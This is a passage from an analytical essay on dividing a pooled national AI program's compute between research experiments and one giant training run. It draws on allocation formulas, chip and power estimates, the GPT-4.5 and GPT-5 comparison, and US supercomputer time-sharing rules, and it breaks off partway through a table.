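| 90% | 25% | 36% | 55% |

If *e* is 1, a program that gives 99 percent of its compute to the final run gets about 4 percent of the best attainable result, since 0.01 × 0.99 is about 4 percent of 0.5 × 0.5. Moderate errors reduce the result much less. If all a program knows is that *e* is between 0.5 and 2, it can give half its compute to experiments and lose at most 16 percent of the best attainable result.

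### Plausible values of *e*

Research models offer two rough ways to estimate *e*. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa uses an equation for the growth of algorithmic efficiency that, without automation, is

$$\dot{A} = L^{\alpha} K^{\zeta} A^{1-\beta}$$

where *L* is labor, *K* is compute and *β* measures how much harder discoveries become as algorithms improve. If labor and compute stay constant for long enough, *A* becomes proportional to *K*<sup>*ζ*/*β*</sup>, so *e* is *ζ*/*β*. Kwa's ranges, which he calls educated guesses, put *ζ* between 0.52 and 0.88 and *β* between 0.3 and 1.

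The other estimate uses growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues show that if algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, 1 percent more effort eventually produces 1 percent more efficiency. In that case, *e* has the same upper limit as the effect of experiment compute on research effort, which was 0.67 in the last section. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort still triples, the limit is 1.4.

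| Basis | *e* | Best experiment share |
|---|---|---|
| METR, lowest combination | 0.52 | 34% |
| METR, middle of each range | 1.06 | 51% |
| METR, highest combination | 2.93 | 75% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, threefold growth | Up to 0.67 | Up to 40% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, tenfold growth | Up to 1.4 | Up to 58% |

These figures are too uncertain to set a budget to the nearest tenth, but none of them supports a split near 99 to 1 for a program that starts from nothing.

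The best split also changes if experiments must grow with the final run to stay useful, as in Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version. Efficiency then depends on *E*/*T*, and the best experiment share rises from *e*/(1+*e*) to *e*, or from a third to a half when *e* is 0.5. If *e* is 1 or more, this version implies that the program should keep shrinking its final run, which is absurd, so it can't be true of all research.

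Gains that appear only at large scale shift the best split toward the final run. Cunningham and colleagues argue that *M* = *AT* is the wrong formula if algorithmic progress depends on scale, and give an extreme alternative in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little training compute to use them. Suppose *e* is 1 and each unit of experiment compute produces enough progress to make use of four units of final-run compute. The best experiment share is then 20 percent instead of 50, because with a larger share the final run would be too small to use the extra discoveries.

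### A single sprint on inherited knowledge

No pooled program would start from nothing. Let *E<sub>0</sub>* be the amount of past experiment compute whose results the program inherits:

$$A = k(E_0 + E)^{e} \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = \frac{eC - E_0}{1+e}$$

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to run no new experiments. This happens whenever the inherited experiments used more than *e* times the program's total budget.

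Inheritance makes a giant final run look far less wasteful. The next table compares the best split with one that gives 99 units to the final run, assuming a budget of 100 units and *e* equal to 1.

| Inherited experiment compute | Best amount for new experiments | Result of the 99-to-1 split, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 4% |
| 20 | 40 | 58% |
| 50 | 25 | 90% |
| 100 | 0 | Over 99.9% |

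How much a program inherits depends on how quickly compute has been growing. Suppose a developer's R&D compute has tripled every year and 90 percent of it has gone to experiments. Its earlier years together used half as much compute as it has this year, so its past experiments equal 45 percent of this year's budget. If the developer spends the year on one model and *e* is 1, it should give 27.5 percent of the budget to new experiments. If it instead does a three-month sprint with a quarter of the budget, its past experiments equal 1.8 times the sprint's compute, and it needs new ones only if *e* is above 1.8.

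The case for concentration is strongest when a government wants one very capable model soon and can use methods that already work. It could then reasonably put nearly all its compute into the final run. It would still need derisking runs, which the calculation leaves out, and it should discount old experiments whose results may not hold at the new scale. It also couldn't simply add up several companies' past experiments, because rivals have probably run many of the same ones.

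### Several generations of models

The calculation changes if the program plans to train more models later, because today's experiments improve those as well. Suppose *e* is 1, every generation has the same budget, and the program inherits experiments worth one generation's budget. It cares equally about a given percentage gain in any of its models. Its best experiment shares are:

| Models planned | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
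|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | – | – |
| Two | 33% | 0% | – |
| Three | 47% | 18% | 0% |

If the program plans two models, the experiments reduce the first model's effective compute by 11 percent and raise the second's by 33 percent. If only the second model mattered, the program should use the entire first budget for experiments, which would double the second model's effective compute. The share of compute used for experiments falls to zero in the last generation because no later model can benefit, but a program that expects to continue indefinitely never reaches a last generation.

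Growing budgets simplify the answer. Let each generation's budget be *g* times the previous one, and let the program always give experiments the same share, *s*. By the next generation, the accumulated stock of experiments is *g* times larger, so an extra GPU-hour of experiments today adds only 1/*g* as much to the next model, in percentage terms, as it does to the current one. It adds 1/*g*<sup>2</sup> as much to the model after that. All these gains add up to *e*/(*sC*), and the program should set them equal to the loss from a smaller final run:

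$$\frac{e}{sC} = \frac{1}{(1-s)C} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{e}{1+e}$$

Inherited knowledge reduces the need for new experiments and later models increase it. Under steady growth the two effects cancel, so the formula is the same as in the basic model. If budgets triple each generation and *e* is 1, a program that plans ahead gives experiments 50 percent of its compute, while one that considers only its current model gives them 40 percent. This gap is therefore largest when inherited knowledge is large compared with the budget, as it is in a short sprint.

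The order of the work also matters. A program with one model to train should use all its chips for experiments and then all of them for the final run, while a continuing program would do both at once. Compute can move between research projects quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 for security reasons, and within a week Astra-class models' share of the chips running its reinforcement-learning workloads had dropped sharply. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. A pooled program could likewise change its split from month to month, although a large pretraining run needs many connected chips for months.

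An older analysis by Epoch AI examined how long a training run should last if the developer has a deadline. Waiting to start gives access to better chips but leaves less time to train. The analysis left out software improvements, which are a further reason to wait, provided researchers use the time for experiments.

### Why companies run more experiments than the model recommends

The basic formula alone doesn't explain how AI developers split their compute. OpenAI's estimated 90 percent experiment share in 2024 would imply an *e* of 9, which means that doubling experiment compute would make algorithms 512 times as efficient. López-Rauhut and colleagues' logs for Moshi would imply an *e* of at least 24, and the budget for SmolLM3 would imply an *e* of about 0.6. The effect of experiments on algorithms can't plausibly vary this much, so most of the variation in these splits must come from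 factors the formula omits.

A company may care more about its later models than its current ones. If budgets triple each generation and each model matters twice as much as the one before, experiments should get 2*e* times as much compute as the final run, instead of *e* times. With *e* equal to 1, the experiments' share of compute rises from half to two-thirds.

Some experiment compute, such as that used for synthetic data and failed trials, also supports the final run without improving algorithms, and a larger run may need more of it. Suppose every GPU-hour of final training needs *d* GPU-hours of this supporting work. Then:

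$$\text{final-run share} = \frac{1}{(1+e)(1+d)}$$

With both *e* and *d* equal to 1, the final run's share is 25 percent. If later models also matter more, as in the previous example, it falls to 17 percent, close to Olmo 3's 17.8 percent. So an ordinary value of *e* can produce a very high experiment share.

If the same experiments help all of a company's models, the split that is best for one is best for the rest, so having several products does not by itself explain a larger experiment share. Products do raise that share if something limits the size of their final runs. For example, a company that keeps its models small to save on serving costs can use the remaining chips for research. The layout of the chips can also limit the size of a run. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) thought OpenAI had one cluster of about 100,000 H100s in 2024 and that its connections between data centers were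 probably too weak for a larger run. The company could still use its other chips for experiments. A state program that built one enormous cluster would not have this limit, so it should expect a larger final-run share than today's companies have.

### Research inference as a third use

A three-way version of the model separates research inference, *I*, from the experiments that test ideas:

$$A = kE^{e}I^{i}, \qquad E + I + T = C$$

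The best shares of compute are *e*/(1+*e*+*i*) for experiments, *i*/(1+*e*+*i*) for research inference and 1/(1+*e*+*i*) for the final run. If *e* is 1 and *i* is 0.25, experiments and the final run get 44 percent each and research inference gets 11 percent.

Nobody has published a good estimate of *i*, but evidence suggests it is above zero. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. It scored them with a compute multiplier, which measures how much a researcher gets from a given amount of experiment compute. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier rose with the amount of text it generated while working. In the most demanding setting, the model had to produce 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it could sit idle, unless the current experiment finished first. It often used the time to make numerical predictions of results and list conditions for stopping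 an experiment early. A program short of experiment compute could therefore recover some of the loss by letting its agents think for longer.

This has a limit because agents also produce more ideas to test. If agents need experiments in a fixed proportion, extra research inference is wasted unless experiment compute grows with it, and *i* would fall toward zero as agents became abundant. The program should then treat agents and experiments as a single package and divide its compute between that and the final run.

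### The AI 2027 allocation

The most detailed public forecast of a three-way split is Dean's, from April 2025. It supports *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. The table gives shares of a leading company's total compute.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
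| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Research automation | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls these figures a best guess. Experiments grow because, in the scenario, automated labor becomes abundant and experiment compute becomes the bottleneck. Research automation stays at 6 percent because more agents would have too little compute to test their ideas. In the allocation model, the ratio of experiments to training runs equals *e*, and in these figures it rises from 0.1 in 2024 to 1.75 at the end of 2027. A constant *e* can't produce this change, but we would expect it if labor and compute are complements.

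The 2024 column now looks wrong. Once customers and monitoring are excluded, it assigns 62 percent of R&D compute to training runs, while Epoch AI later estimated about 10 percent for OpenAI's final runs. Dean's category is broader, because it can include training for models the company never releases. But the training Dean describes for 2024 is one pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months, plus reinforcement learning on the same number for two and a half months. That would occupy an average of about 54,000 H100s over the year, or 22 percent of the company's 250,000. The column assigns 40 percent of all compute to training runs, which leaves 18 points with no stated use.

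Research automation probably started later than Dean expected and then grew much faster. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported the 100-fold, six-month rise in coding inference's share of research compute mentioned in the last section. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, coding inference must have started the year at 1 percent of research compute or less. Dean had projected 3 percent of all compute for research automation in 2025, though the comparison is rough because coding may not be all of research automation. OpenAI's internal use of agent tokens grew only about 22-fold over the same period. If the two figures cover similar work, compute per token rose several-fold, perhaps because researchers switched to larger models.

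By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every workday of human labor in the research organization. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, so the average was at least $940. For every thousand researchers, that is at least $235 million over 250 workdays, or a little under 1 percent of the $30 billion that Dean projected for a leading company's compute in 2026. OpenAI's real cost would be lower than the customer price, and it has not published the number of researchers or the share of compute they use.

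OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and it expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. This fits the direction of Dean's forecast but does not show whether experiments will reach 35 percent of compute, because OpenAI's compute grew over the same period.

### Other published models

Other models of compute allocation give very different answers, largely because they divide different things.

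| Work | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* | Training and running a model | About half each |
| *GATE* (2025) | Training and inference across the economy | 90% for training in 2024, 70% in 2028 |
| *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) | Data work and the final run | 80% for data work |
| *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) | Capability research, safety research and customers | No single figure |

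Epoch AI's rule of spending equally on training and inference uses the same math as the model here. It assumes that using ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same performance to a tenth. If the same cut took only about three times as much training compute (the square root of ten), two-thirds of the spending would go to training.

*GATE* is an economic model of automation in which a planner chooses the split for society. The 90 and 70 percent figures come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which lists them alongside the *AI 2027* allocation. Both figures are much higher than Dean's 40 percent, partly because GATE has only two categories, so its training share includes work that Dean lists separately.

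The 80 percent rule for data applies to open language-model projects with a fixed development budget. It assumes that such projects use most of their compute on the final run, which was true of SmolLM3 but not of Olmo 3. If improving data counts as experimentation, the rule implies an *e* of 4, higher than any of the estimates above. The rule is easier to defend if much of the data work is generating text, because the amount of text a developer needs is proportional to the size of the run.

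*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* treats capability research as a single category, but it is relevant to the size of the compute budget. It infers from Anthropic's statements to investors that the company turns away paying customers to keep compute for research, and so values that compute more than the revenue it would earn. A state program with few customers could use for research the chips that a company would use to serve customers, which would ease the tradeoff between experiments and a large run.

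None of these works solves for the best split between experiments and a final run. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes older forecasting models as including experiment compute and the compute that runs automated researchers as separate inputs. Tadepalli leaves the choice among all the uses of compute to future research.

A pooled program could estimate *e* from its own records. It could train two models with the same compute, one using its current recipe and the other using the recipe from a year earlier, and compare their algorithmic efficiency. If accumulated experiment compute had tripled over the year and efficiency had risen 2.4-fold, *e* would be ln 2.4 / ln 3, or 0.8, and the best experiment share would be 44 percent. This would be an upper estimate if the research staff had also grown. The compute records should be fairly easy to assemble. Chan and colleagues expect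 that frontier companies already track their compute closely to manage costs and plan infrastructure, and think the main difficulty is deciding which category each job belongs in.

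## Whether one giant run would starve experimentation

The starvation argument needs four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. The giant run and the experiments need the same machines.
2. The run takes most of the pool for a long time.
3. The program can't make up for the experiments it loses.
4. Losing those experiments costs more capability than the larger run adds.

Small experiments can mostly use machines that a giant run doesn't need, but large experiments can't. A pool of all the AI chips in the United States would probably have room for both the run and the experiments, while a pool of the leading labs' research chips might not. The larger run probably adds more capability over a year or two than the lost experiments would have, but less over several years.

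### Epoch AI's estimate of a national run

Berg and Ho estimated the size of a national run in two ways, from spending and from chip supply. Spending $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as the Apollo program at its peak, would pay for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. For the second estimate, they projected Nvidia's sales and the US share of them. A project that pooled most of the country's AI chips at the end of 2027 would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, and they put a 100-day run on all of them at around 3 × 10^29 FLOP. (Using the 40 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic from their first estimate gives 1.9 × 10^29.) Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29, about 500 times the largest run known in July 2025 and 10,000 times GPT-4's training run.

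This estimate puts every chip on the run, which is the most extreme split. In a note, Berg and Ho also consider a project that keeps the existing ratio of total compute to the largest run's compute. Pooling would still make the largest run four to five times bigger, which they think would bring scaling forward by about a year.

More recent data gives a slightly smaller multiple. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1.00 million and SpaceX's AI business 0.62 million. Together they used 6.1 million, 3.5 times OpenAI's total. The program can make this gain only once, because it would then have no more labs to absorb.

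### The estimate against 2026 data

Private companies already spend more on AI than the imagined project would. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, about four times the annual budget in Berg and Ho's first calculation. Because companies are already spending this money, a government would now change the size of the largest run mainly by pooling chips and choosing how to divide them.

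The US also got the chips early, passing 27 million H100-equivalents more than a year ahead of the estimate by either of two calculations. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI figures for July 2026 in which 12 million H100-equivalents make up about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of roughly 44 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the US share of AI compute since 2022 at 72 percent, which would be 32 million of that total. A rougher calculation from sales gives a lower figure. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the US would have had 24 million by mid-2026 and 30 million by the end of September.

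If sales keep growing at that rate, the US will have nearly 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and Berg and Ho's run would need just over a quarter of them. But most of those chips don't belong to AI labs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and they use much of it for cloud customers and for systems such as the one that chooses posts for Instagram feeds. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so a government that took over those two companies would get some rental contracts and very few chips.

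The giant run would take a much larger share of the pool if the government pooled only the five labs' research compute. If the labs' total compute triples each year, as the world's stock did in 2025, they will have about 55 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and customers in 2025. If all five labs did the same, about 27.5 million would be available for R&D, and the giant run would take practically all of it. So whether the run takes most of the pool depends on whether the program can also use chips that now serve customers or belong to other businesses.

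Berg and Ho's figure for electricity looks too low. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Even if efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, as Berg and Ho assumed, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 15 gigawatts at the end of 2027. They seem to have reduced the power in proportion to utilization, but a chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed can still draw most of its maximum power. OpenAI alone expects capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, so the country may well have enough power for the run, though it won't all be in one place.

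### Which machines each kind of work needs

In pretraining, thousands of chips work on different parts of the same batch of text. After each step, they have to combine their results and update the model before the next step can begin, so one slow connection delays every chip. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, each update is 1.6 terabytes at 4 bytes per parameter. If a step lasts about six seconds and the developer wants to spend only one of them on communication between two sites, the link has to carry 13 terabits a second. A modern fiber-optic cable can do this, and Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023. But larger models and faster chips require more bandwidth.

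No single site could do the run that Berg and Ho describe. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) identifies SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data center, and Epoch AI reports a target of about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million for the New Mexico site at the end of 2028. The run would need more than five sites as large as the one projected for New Mexico, a year before the first site of that size is due.

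The pool would also contain several kinds of chip. The five labs mostly use Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and Anthropic rents all three. Spreading one pretraining run over all of them would be a large engineering project. A sensible program would probably do the run on well-connected chips of one type and leave the rest for other work. That would leave some compute for experiments even if nobody had planned to reserve it.

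Small experiments do well on leftover machines, such as the older chips that the BLOOM project used for its trials. But even when most runs are small, leftover machines may not be able to handle most of the experiment compute, because a minority of large runs can use most of it, as happened in Kyutai's work on Moshi.

A giant run also makes the useful experiments bigger. A trial at a thousandth of the scale of the run that Berg and Ho describe would take about ten times GPT-4's training compute. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, the largest at the time, could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size a month. One trial would occupy the entire site for 12 or 13 days. Experiments of this size need the same kind of machine as the final run, and the run would displace them first.

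Reinforcement learning may increase the competition for scattered chips. The generators, which produce attempts at problems, don't have to exchange an update after every training step, so they can be further apart than pretraining chips. In Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning runs, generators used more than twice as many GPU-hours as trainers. If this stage becomes a large part of a giant run, the run could spread to the small clusters that would otherwise be left for experiments.

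### Dividing the compute of five labs

Suppose five labs each have 100 units of R&D compute and spend 10 on a final run and 90 on experiments. A government then pools all 500 units. Suppose also that a useful trial takes a thousandth of the compute of a final run. The next table shows how many trials fit within the experiment budget at the size that was useful to a separate lab and at the size useful for the program's own run.

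| Arrangement | Final run | Experiments | Experiments per unit of final run | Trials at the old size | Near-frontier trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separate lab | 10 | 90 | 9 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Pool, same run as before | 10 | 490 | 49 | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| Pool, unchanged split | 50 | 450 | 9 | 45,000 | 9,000 |
| Pool, even split | 250 | 250 | 1 | 25,000 | 1,000 |
| Pool, giant run | 450 | 50 | 0.11 | 5,000 | 111 |

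With an even split, the program's researchers have 250 units for experiments, nearly three times as much as any lab had. But they can do only a ninth as many near-frontier trials as one lab could, because each trial is 25 times larger. Which number matters depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the final run, which is unresolved. If they don't have to, an even split doesn't starve experimentation, at least compared with a single lab. If they do, even the unchanged split reduces the number of near-frontier trials, from 45,000 across the five labs to 9,000 in the pool.

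Only the giant run leaves researchers with less experiment compute than a single lab had, both in total and per person. They get 50 units instead of 90, and the combined staff of five labs has to share them.

Pooling also ends duplicated trials, which could free a lot of compute. Suppose half of each lab's experiments are common to all five labs and the other half are unique to that lab. The program can run the shared experiments once for 45 units and the rest for 225, so it needs 270 units to learn everything the five labs would have learned separately with 450. That leaves 230 for a final run 23 times as large as any lab's. The even split, with 250 units for experiments, would lose very little.

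This is the best argument that a program could have a giant run and keep its experiments. But nobody outside the labs knows how much they duplicate each other's work. If only a tenth of each lab's experiments were common to all five, the program would need 414 units to repeat the labs' work, saving just 36. Some duplication is also worth the compute, since a second lab may catch a mistake in the first one's result. And the experiments the program repeated would be sized for a run of 10 units, so their results might not hold for a run of 230.

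### A hundred days without experiments

A run that uses the whole pool for 100 days takes 27 percent of a year's compute. On an annual account this looks moderate, only a little above MiniMax's estimated final-run share of 23 percent. But if the run really uses every chip, experiments stop for more than three months. The program could do the same amount of training more slowly:

| Share of the pool used by the run | Length of the run | Share left for experiments during the run |
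|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 days | 0% |
| 50% | 200 days | 50% |
| 27% | 365 days | 73% |

Slower runs end with more outdated methods, because researchers mostly can't add new discoveries to a run that has already started. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a year-long run finishes with a recipe only a third as efficient as the newest one. Outside estimates put developers' largest runs at three to four months, according to gw, which suggests that developers don't think a year-long run is worthwhile. A 200-day run on half the pool would be a reasonable compromise for a program that wanted to continue its research during the run.

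Even a complete halt would mostly delay research rather than destroy it, because researchers could do their planned experiments once the run ended. If the halt sets them back by the full 100 days and efficiency normally triples each year, later models will have about 26 percent less effective compute than they would have had on the same date without the halt. If efficiency normally grows tenfold each year, the loss is 47 percent. More chips could make up part of this loss. If the pool grows 2.5-fold in a year, experiments that would take 100 days on today's pool will then take 40.

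After a giant run, the program couldn't quickly catch up on all the experiments it had postponed, because many depend on the results of earlier ones. Ten trials that must follow one another take ten times as long as one, however many chips are free. The halt would also stop the AI agents that now do much of the labs' research work, since they run on chips too. Some researchers might leave, which would be harder to reverse. Mark Zuckerberg promised recruits to Meta's superintelligence lab "industry-leading levels of compute" along with enormous pay in 2025, so compute evidently matters to the people a program would want to keep.

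Berg and Ho warn that derisking takes time, but this delay partly helps experimentation. Suppose the program approaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP from 4 × 10^26, the largest run known when they wrote, through trials of 4 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^28. Each trial lasts 100 days to reveal problems that appear late, as Arcee's did. The first uses about 2 percent of the pool and the second 20 percent, which leaves most of it free for other experiments during the 200 days before the giant run. Discoveries made late in that period would come too late for either trial to test, so the program would have to leave them out of the giant run or risk including them untested.

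On the same schedule, a single sprint takes 300 days, of which the final run takes 100. A government that skipped the trials to save time would risk 27 percent of a year's compute on an untested recipe.

### How long a larger run stays ahead

In the five-lab example, the giant run is nine times as large as the run under an unchanged split. The experiments are worth more only if the program with 450 units of experiment compute makes its algorithms nine times as efficient as those of the program with 50. How long this takes depends on how quickly research improves efficiency.

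Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a low estimate of how fast pretraining becomes more efficient. They trained small models with the public recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The study misses improvements that need scale, because its largest models used only 10^19 FLOP, and it also misses anything companies kept secret. Other published estimates range up to tenfold a year.

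The table shows how long the program with the giant run keeps its lead. In the middle column, the program makes no further algorithmic progress. The last column uses Greenblatt's model, in which a cut from 450 to 50 units slows research to 37 percent of its former pace.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency with 450 units | Lead if the other program's research stops entirely | Lead if its research slows to 37% |
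|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold a year | 3.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Threefold a year | 2.0 years | 3.2 years |
| Tenfold a year | 11 months | 18 months |

These results weaken the starvation argument as it applies to the next model but support it over a long program. The allocation model in the last section supported the same conclusion. A government that cares about its position one year from now would do better with the giant run in every row, except in the middle column at tenfold growth, where the two programs would be almost equal. Over six years, it would do better with the experiments in every row.

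The lead could be shorter or longer than the table indicates. If progress depends on near-frontier trials, the giant-run program's research would slow to 14 percent because it has 81 times fewer of them, and at threefold growth the lead would last 2.3 years instead of 3.2. But discoveries get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which would slow the better-supplied program more and lengthen the lead. The calculation also treats all progress as a way to save training compute, but a new method may produce abilities that extra training with the old method would not.

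### What a giant run could do for research

The strongest reason to concentrate compute, which the table leaves out, is that a better model might speed up the research itself. The data METR published about Anthropic provides some tentative evidence for this. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of model capabilities and suggested that it shows a substantial jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, followed by faster progress from using Mythos inside the company. A trend 1.63 times as steep after the jump fits the data quite well.

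If a giant run raised the pace of research by 63 percent, the program would make up for a 100-day halt in about 160 days (100 / 0.63) and be ahead after that. With a gain of only 10 percent, recovery would take 1,000 days, nearly three years. The relevant gain is over the smaller model that the program would otherwise have trained, and it may be much less than the gain from having Mythos instead of its predecessor.

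The evidence for the 63 percent figure is thin. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. dprkay's reading is one person's fit to the few points that remained. A steeper capability trend could also come from more experiment compute, as Tadepalli argued about the same assessment. A giant model also takes a lot of compute to run, so a program that wanted thousands of copies to do research right after training would again have to choose between using compute for agents and using it for the experiments they propose.

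A large model can help researchers even if it does no research itself. Developers can use it to write training data for smaller models, which then learn some of its abilities with a fraction of the compute. A program with few customers might value the giant model mainly as a source of training data.

Some methods also become more valuable with scale, as the move to the Transformer seems to have done. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a standard model at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If that multiplier rises steadily, it grows by about 30 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. It would then be about 20 percent higher in a run five times larger, and about twice as high in a run 500 times larger. Pooling the compute of five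 labs would therefore bring a real added benefit, but a small one compared with the fivefold increase in compute.

Davidson suspects that the effect is also small in the companies' own figures, because they probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, before compute has grown much. His numbers are only illustrative, and he asks companies to replace them by publishing data on how well each year's algorithms perform when trained with the previous year's compute. A pooled program could run this test with little compute and learn how much of its recent progress depended on larger runs.

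### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI tried both approaches within a year. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came from a very large pretraining run. GPT-5, released that August, was probably the first model in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 still performed better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, because OpenAI had focused on post-training.

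Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, which made much more post-training compute useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. The $200 million figure is one of Epoch's estimates for GPT-4.5, and the other is about $400 million. By this illustration, one line of research was worth about as much as the ninefold larger run in the five-lab example.

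Other measurements support the same conclusion. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared, although one of its four measures, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

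Although GPT-5 was cheaper to train, it wasn't cheaper to develop. OpenAI's main final run got smaller, but its projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Anyone who accepts the starvation argument would recommend this shift. Epoch AI also says OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5 because that would have needed more time, training data and experiment compute than the company had. Each test takes longer and uses more chips when the model is bigger. A pooled program could run into the same problem on a larger scale, with a giant pretrained model and too little compute left to learn how to post-train it.

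The comparison is less decisive than it looks. GPT-4.5 did not starve OpenAI's research, since it took only a small part of R&D compute spending and the experiments behind the reasoning models went ahead at the same time. OpenAI was also under pressure from rivals to release something soon, which a state program without domestic competitors might not be. The opportunity was also unusual, because post-training had used so little compute that OpenAI could multiply that compute many times without making the whole run much larger. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that this could last little more than a year, because post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months, and predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

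OpenAI has since returned to pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that, by the measure OpenAI published in November 2026, GPT-4.5's pretraining was about as good as that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. GPT-4.5's large run had put OpenAI roughly a year ahead in pretraining, an advantage it gave up when it built GPT-5 on a smaller model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2's is far better than GPT-5.2's. Better methods and larger runs both lower the loss, so this improvement doesn't confirm the prediction about GPT-6's compute.

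If gw is right that OpenAI's researchers had accumulated two years of pretraining improvements before a run could use them, the company also had the opposite problem, with plenty of experiments but no suitable final run. Its discoveries did not improve its products in the meantime. A program that kept postponing its large run to protect its experiments would waste compute in the same way.

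## How governments have shared out computing power, and which rules a pooled program could use

The starvation argument assumes that the leaders of a pooled program would choose the giant run. No government has yet pooled its developers' compute, but several allocate time on machines they own or rent. The US Department of Energy favors large jobs but usually gives each project only a few percent of a machine's annual computing time. South Korea first divided chips among competing teams and now plans to give ten times as many to a single project.

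### Large jobs on US supercomputers

Supercomputer centers distinguish capability computing, in which one job fills much of a machine, from capacity computing, in which it runs many smaller jobs. Allcock, Rich and colleagues, some of whom work at Argonne National Laboratory, describe capability jobs as science that is too big to run anywhere else or would take impractically long. A final pretraining run is capability work and a batch of ablations is capacity work, even if the ablations use more chip time in total.

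The department's largest machines for open science are at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Three programs share time on these machines, under terms set out by INCITE (2024), the largest of the three.

| Program | Share of time | Purpose | How projects get time |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Large projects in any field | Yearly call, peer review and technical assessment |
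| ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) | 30% | Risky projects that serve the department's mission | Yearly call and peer review |
| Director's discretionary time | Up to 10% | Preparation and the center's own goals | Applications at any time |

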